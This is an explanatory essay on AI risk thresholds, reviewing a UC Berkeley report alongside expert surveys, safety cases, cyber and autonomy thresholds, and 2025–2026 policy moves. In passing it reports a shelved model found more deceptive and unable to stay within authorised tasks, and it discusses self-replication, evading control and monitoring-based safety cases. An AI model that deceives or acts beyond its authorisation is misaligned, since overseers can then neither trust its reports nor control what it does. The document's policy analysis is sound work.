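Raman and colleagues use "misinformation" to mean false information spread without intent to deceive. A model may invent a fact, agree with a user's mistaken belief, or fail to correct an error in a question. The report doesn't set a single limit on these behaviours because the harm depends on how the model is used. An invented fact is harmless in a novel, and bad advice about house plants does less damage than bad advice about medicine.

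The UC Berkeley report recommends stricter limits for fields such as medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing. It would prohibit a use if the model's answers are very uncertain and the possible harm is high. Its general threshold covers misinformation that causes immediate severe harm and could cause more as it spreads, such as false claims about vaccines in a pandemic. Developers would also have to estimate whether the harm is reversible and how far a claim is likely to spread. The report suggests a six-level scale for measuring spread, from a claim that stays within one community on one platform to one that prompts a government response.

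To measure uncertainty, Raman and colleagues recommend calibration, which means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence but gets only 700 right overstates its reliability by 20 percentage points. A hospital with a well-calibrated model could send every answer below a certain confidence to a doctor.

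Calibration doesn't make a model accurate. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, and always states 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but right only about half the time. A model that is well calibrated on general questions may be badly calibrated on rare diseases. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose what kinds of data they trained on, so that companies using the model can adjust its confidence scores for their own field. They also cite evidence that training a model to hallucinate less can make its calibration worse.

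The report borrows its numerical limits from medical device standards. One common standard is 95% reliability, demonstrated with 95% confidence. Raman and colleagues also cite a US Food and Drug Administration figure of 99.99% reliability for emergency injectors, which they equate with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. That failure rate actually requires 99.999% reliability, since 99.99% allows 1 failure in 10,000.

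This tenfold difference would change the number of test trials needed by about the same factor. To demonstrate 95% reliability with 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At the same confidence level, it needs about 30,000 for 99.99% reliability and about 300,000 for 99.999%.

Device standards also don't suit language models well. An injector does the same job every time, but a medical chatbot constantly receives new questions, so 30,000 correct answers may be little evidence of how it would handle a question unlike the earlier ones. And 95% reliability would be poor for a widely used chatbot, because one that answered a million health questions a day would get 50,000 wrong.

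### Combining estimates of cyber risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to the 2025 report, and five of its six authors also wrote that report. It found that companies' cyber thresholds are only weakly linked to evidence. Companies use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, and often take earlier AI models as the baseline. They also treat a threshold as a yes-or-no cutoff, with no probability attached.

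A few companies do use numerical thresholds. Those of the developer Magic include a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but later removed it. Jackson and colleagues also worry that companies concentrate on spectacular attacks, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended network, and neglect the ways AI improves ordinary ones.

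The UC Berkeley researchers propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each node represents something uncertain, such as whether a filter catches a message, and the arrows show which probabilities depend on which. Analysts can combine test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion in one network, then update it when new evidence arrives.

Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, automated AI messages tailored to their targets had a click rate of 54%, about the same as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

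Jackson and colleagues sketch a network but don't give probabilities for it, so the rest of this example uses invented figures. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing messages. The average click rate among messages that arrive is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%. Suppose also that half of companies have a filter that catches 97.25% of both kinds of message, and the other half have no filter. About 51% of messages get through, so the chance that a message leads to a click is about 17%.

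Suppose attackers adapt, and the filter catches only 60 of 100 messages in a new test. If analysts give the old estimate the weight of 100 messages, the combined detection rate is about 79%. The chance of a click rises to 20%, and analysts don't have to rebuild the rest of the network. They can also reason backwards from a click, which raises the probability that AI wrote the message from 50% to 82%, because AI messages account for 27 of every 33 clicks.

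If the limit were 18%, the new test would push the risk over it. But the result depends heavily on the invented figures. If only a tenth of companies had the filter, the original chance of a click would have been 30%, so that assumption matters more than the new evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn evaluation results into probabilities, and that deciding how much risk is intolerable is a social question, not a statistical one. For now, the method is more useful for finding which facts matter most than for deciding whether a model is acceptable.

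The phishing experiment is also relevant to the 2025 report's persuasion threshold, which depends on whether AI gives fraudsters better methods than existing ones. AI messages did much better than traditional phishing but only matched messages written by experts. If traditional phishing is the baseline, models had arguably crossed this threshold before the report came out, though a click doesn't mean the fraud succeeded.

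### The cyber and autonomy thresholds in 2026

Leading models have now crossed at least the first part of the cyber threshold, which concerns help with novel or highly sophisticated attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Astra and a successor had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

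These results don't show whether attackers are outpacing defenders, because the institute's simulation had no active defenders, and defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Jackson and colleagues reword this part of the threshold to depend on how easily defenders can block attacks and recover from them, which is easier to measure. For example, a regulator could compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long companies take to repair it.

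Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work the month before, under human supervision. This probably crosses the autonomy threshold for open-ended work that contributes to critical steps in improving models. It is harder to tell whether Claude "substantially accelerates" research. If people would otherwise have done that 26% and Claude did it instantly, research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. Claude might also speed up the work that people still lead. The report doesn't specify how large an acceleration is substantial.

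The autonomy thresholds also include a model's ability to copy itself. Raman and colleagues write that self-replication can be a red line and that the threshold should be set several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety. But their list puts the threshold at self-replication itself, so a developer who followed it would not treat the risk as intolerable until a model could copy itself.

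## Who sets the threshold and what happens when it is crossed

Raman and colleagues recommend that regulators decide how much harm society will tolerate, after consulting the communities most at risk and experts in fields such as national security and human rights. Developers would then show that their models stay below that level, and state bodies such as AI safety institutes would check the evidence. A threshold should be specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

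Developers would present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. Raman and colleagues take the idea from a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in which a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. A capability threshold marks roughly where the first of these arguments stops working. Test results may be enough for a model below the threshold, but once a model crosses it, the developer has to defend its safeguards or the model's trustworthiness, which is much harder.

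Safety cases also shift the burden of proof from regulators to developers. A developer has to find evidence that its model is safe, rather than a regulator having to find evidence that it is dangerous, so missing evidence counts against release. Raman and colleagues concede that a safety case is difficult to make for a general-purpose model, because its abilities interact and its uses vary. They still expect the requirement to encourage gradual releases and competition between companies over whose safety case is best.

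### Why regulators should set the limit

Companies profit from releasing models, and Raman and colleagues do not think self-regulation has proven able to deal with harm to society as a whole. They also argue that tolerance for risk differs between countries. A power failure that costs $5 billion is 0.02% of a $25 trillion economy but a quarter of a $20 billion one. A model that works worse for one ethnic group may do more damage to public trust in a country with a history of mistreating that group.

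This second argument creates a problem that the report doesn't resolve. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block access from countries with strict limits, but it can't do this with an open-weight model. If each country sets its own limit, the most tolerant country with an open-weight developer effectively sets the limit for everyone.

### What the surveys found

Raman and colleagues support their case with an expert survey. They write that 51–78% of the experts agreed that third parties need to set thresholds, and that almost 97% thought an immediate halt after a breach was "certainly technically feasible", but the survey did not measure either.

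Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was a package in which a third party sets red lines, and the company monitors its models against them and prepares to halt immediately after a breach. Depending on the kind of risk, 51–78% of the experts agreed that this package would be effective. The question did not cover whether a third party would set better limits than a company, and the researchers warn that calling a measure effective does not mean supporting its adoption.

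The 97% figure is the share of experts who did not mark the package "not feasible". About two people chose that option, which was for measures that the science was too immature to implement robustly. The 97% includes anyone who answered "I don't know" or doubted that the package would work.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions leave out many practical difficulties. Only a quarter of the invited experts took part, and about six of the 76 worked in industry. Thresholds still made the survey's list of eight priority measures, but incident reporting (70–91%) and outside audits before release (62–87%) had broader support. Safety cases did worse. They scored relatively low on effectiveness, and about 7% of respondents called sharing them infeasible,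 one of the highest figures for any measure.

Schuett and colleagues directly asked respondents who should set thresholds, so their survey is better evidence on that question. Respondents rated each option from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
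| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

These results support the Berkeley researchers' call for wide consultation more than their reliance on regulators. Respondents were neutral about governments and companies working together, for example with governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds. That example is close to the Berkeley plan without the consultation. They also preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and some participants doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool.

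### How developers should respond

Raman and colleagues name four main responses to rising risk:

- Developers should test further when a result is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold a model is on.
- They should add safeguards or do more alignment work when risk rises substantially but does not call for a halt.
- Regulators can bar a model from sensitive uses. A model with even a slight risk of leaking private data might be unsuitable for health or voter records but acceptable elsewhere.
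- Developers should stop development or release when a strict threshold is crossed, as might happen with CBRN weapons.

The response should also depend on how well society can defend itself. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyber attacks, because physical defences usually take more time and money than software patches.

UC Berkeley's recommendations call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify accepting them, but also state that "not all thresholds warrant an immediate halt". The two statements are compatible if a threshold is an early warning. For example, a model that raises novices' scores by 30 points crosses the 25-point threshold but may still leave them well short of experts. The developer can then respond without halting, as long as the risk never becomes severe.

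The report classifies "substantial" increases inconsistently. Under its CBRN rules, a model that provides a "substantial" lowering of barriers presents an intolerable risk, but a footnote elsewhere describes a substantial increase as "critical" and places it distinctly below the intolerable level. If the CBRN wording is right, a developer that continues with extra monitoring at this level is accepting a risk that nothing can justify. The footnote is more consistent with a safety margin, and the CBRN rules would be clearer if they also called this level critical.

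Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should be applied without counting safeguards. Adding safeguards cannot bring a model back under such a threshold, so the developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or stop. A halt should therefore be the default for these thresholds.

Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly supported pausing when a model crosses a red line (1.27), which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They were less supportive of pausing when a model crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards (0.83). They were neutral on making risk thresholds a strict rule for release, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

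### "How to Say No"

In June 2025, Newman, Raman and the report's three other authors published *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* in Tech Policy Press. They argued that models were approaching the companies' own thresholds and that plans for responding must include refusing a release.

They gave two examples, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections after its biological weapons trial. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyber attacks, and that a revision might reach the full threshold within months. Google had sped up its work on safeguards in response.

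Neither example shows a company ignoring its own limit. Google's alert worked as a margin of safety should, and Anthropic added protections as a precaution. But Opus 4 had crossed the Berkeley report's 25-point threshold, so whether Anthropic should have withheld the model depends on whose threshold applies. Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set its threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

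Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set thresholds, test models and warn when models get close to a threshold. Governments, universities, standards bodies and civil society groups could take part if they had enough autonomy. The researchers doubt that cross-industry groups are independent enough, because nearly all of these groups' funding comes from leading developers. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers do not have the final word on safety. The comparison supports outside oversight, but drug regulators can rely on clinical trials of a product with a defined use, and general-purpose models have no equivalent yet.

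### Practice since the report

Schuett and colleagues cite the Berkeley report as part of a small early literature on AI thresholds. The EU was already drafting rules on unacceptable risk before the report came out, so similarities between the report's recommendations and later policies are not alone evidence of influence.

The final EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires margins of safety. Developers that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, or other criteria, for deciding what is acceptable, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their margins must allow for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail, which are largely the reasons the Berkeley researchers give for having a margin. But the Code does not specify the margin's size, and the developer chooses the criteria. One company could leave a margin of 30 points on a test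 where another leaves two, as long as each can justify its choice. Signing is voluntary, although the Code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to the proposed division of labour, in that the law itself defines how severe the harm must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, serious crimes or cyber attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify such risks, but they set those thresholds themselves.

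Legislators have decided how much harm is catastrophic, but not how likely that harm must be before a developer has to stop. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes most of the slow harms that Raman and colleagues added to their report. If a thousand hiring systems each discriminate against a few hundred people, no single incident meets the definition of catastrophic harm.

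Companies' commitments to halt have weakened in some respects. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had commitments along the lines of pausing when they could not adequately mitigate a dangerous capability. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, however, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a slippery slope. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, *Time* reported.

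In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that a company can refuse a release at some commercial cost. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result, so outsiders could not have relied on the company to make the same choice under more pressure.

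The White House agreement of the same month adds outside checks but sets no outside limit on risk. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. It calls for independent audits, internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. An auditor can report that a company follows its own controls, but without an agreed limit, auditors have no common standard for judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

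Some see the voluntary approach as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He wants legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training, a power the Joint Commitment gives to no public body. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

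Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, much as in a safety case. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

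Perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as compute. It measures general ability, so it cannot distinguish a model that knows a lot about history from one that knows a lot about pathogens. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It might help decide when a model needs closer testing, but it is a poor way to identify intolerable risk.

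### Objections to outside thresholds

Some critics argue that acceptable risk is a political choice, and that a number can make it look like a technical one. The 25-point rule for CBRN weapons is an example, because uplift studies don't show that 24 points is tolerable and 25 is not. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey gave similar, lukewarm ratings to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

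A threshold that uses a word such as "substantial" instead of a number still involves a choice about how much harm to tolerate, but the wording makes that choice harder to see. The public can reasonably debate how many deaths or how much damage to tolerate, while specialists estimate which capabilities would lead to that harm. Technical knowledge matters much less for the public's question than for the specialists', which weakens the concern of some survey participants that the public knows too little to contribute.

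A limit set by outsiders may also be out of date or too strict. If a regulator had written the Berkeley report's 60% limit on models recognising tests into law, it would probably have had to stop most frontier development by now or ignore its own rule. Raman and colleagues would accept some excessive caution, but they also want thresholds to change as evidence improves, and respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly favoured frequent updates (1.47). A legislature could fix the tolerable harm in law and let a specialist body revise the tests. That would deal with outdated tests, but a strict limit would still delay useful models, and the report does not estimate the benefits that would be lost.

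David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that large companies will support rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A $5 million model test would take 0.05% of a $10 billion budget but 5% of a $100 million one. Governments can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from many of its duties, or by paying for shared tests. Exemptions become risky if small developers can build dangerous models cheaply.

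The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Testing requirements could favour large companies, but a waiting period for much stronger models would restrict the leading developers first and give rivals time to catch up. Schuett and colleagues also found that private-sector respondents were much less keen than others on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). That doesn't rule out capture, since the largest developers may want different rules from the rest of the industry.

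Another objection is that the Berkeley report calls too many kinds of harm intolerable. If the word covers both a pandemic and widespread job losses, and crossing only some of the thresholds leads to a halt, companies may come to treat them all as negotiable. Raman and colleagues also have reason to worry that a short list would excuse companies from ordinary harms, but addressing that worry doesn't require one label for every harm. Schuett and colleagues reproduce a list of scientists' red lines that covers self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, serious cyber attacks and deception, but leaves out discrimination and unemployment. Regulators could reserve automatic halts for a short list like this and use audits, restrictions on use and liability for the slower harms.
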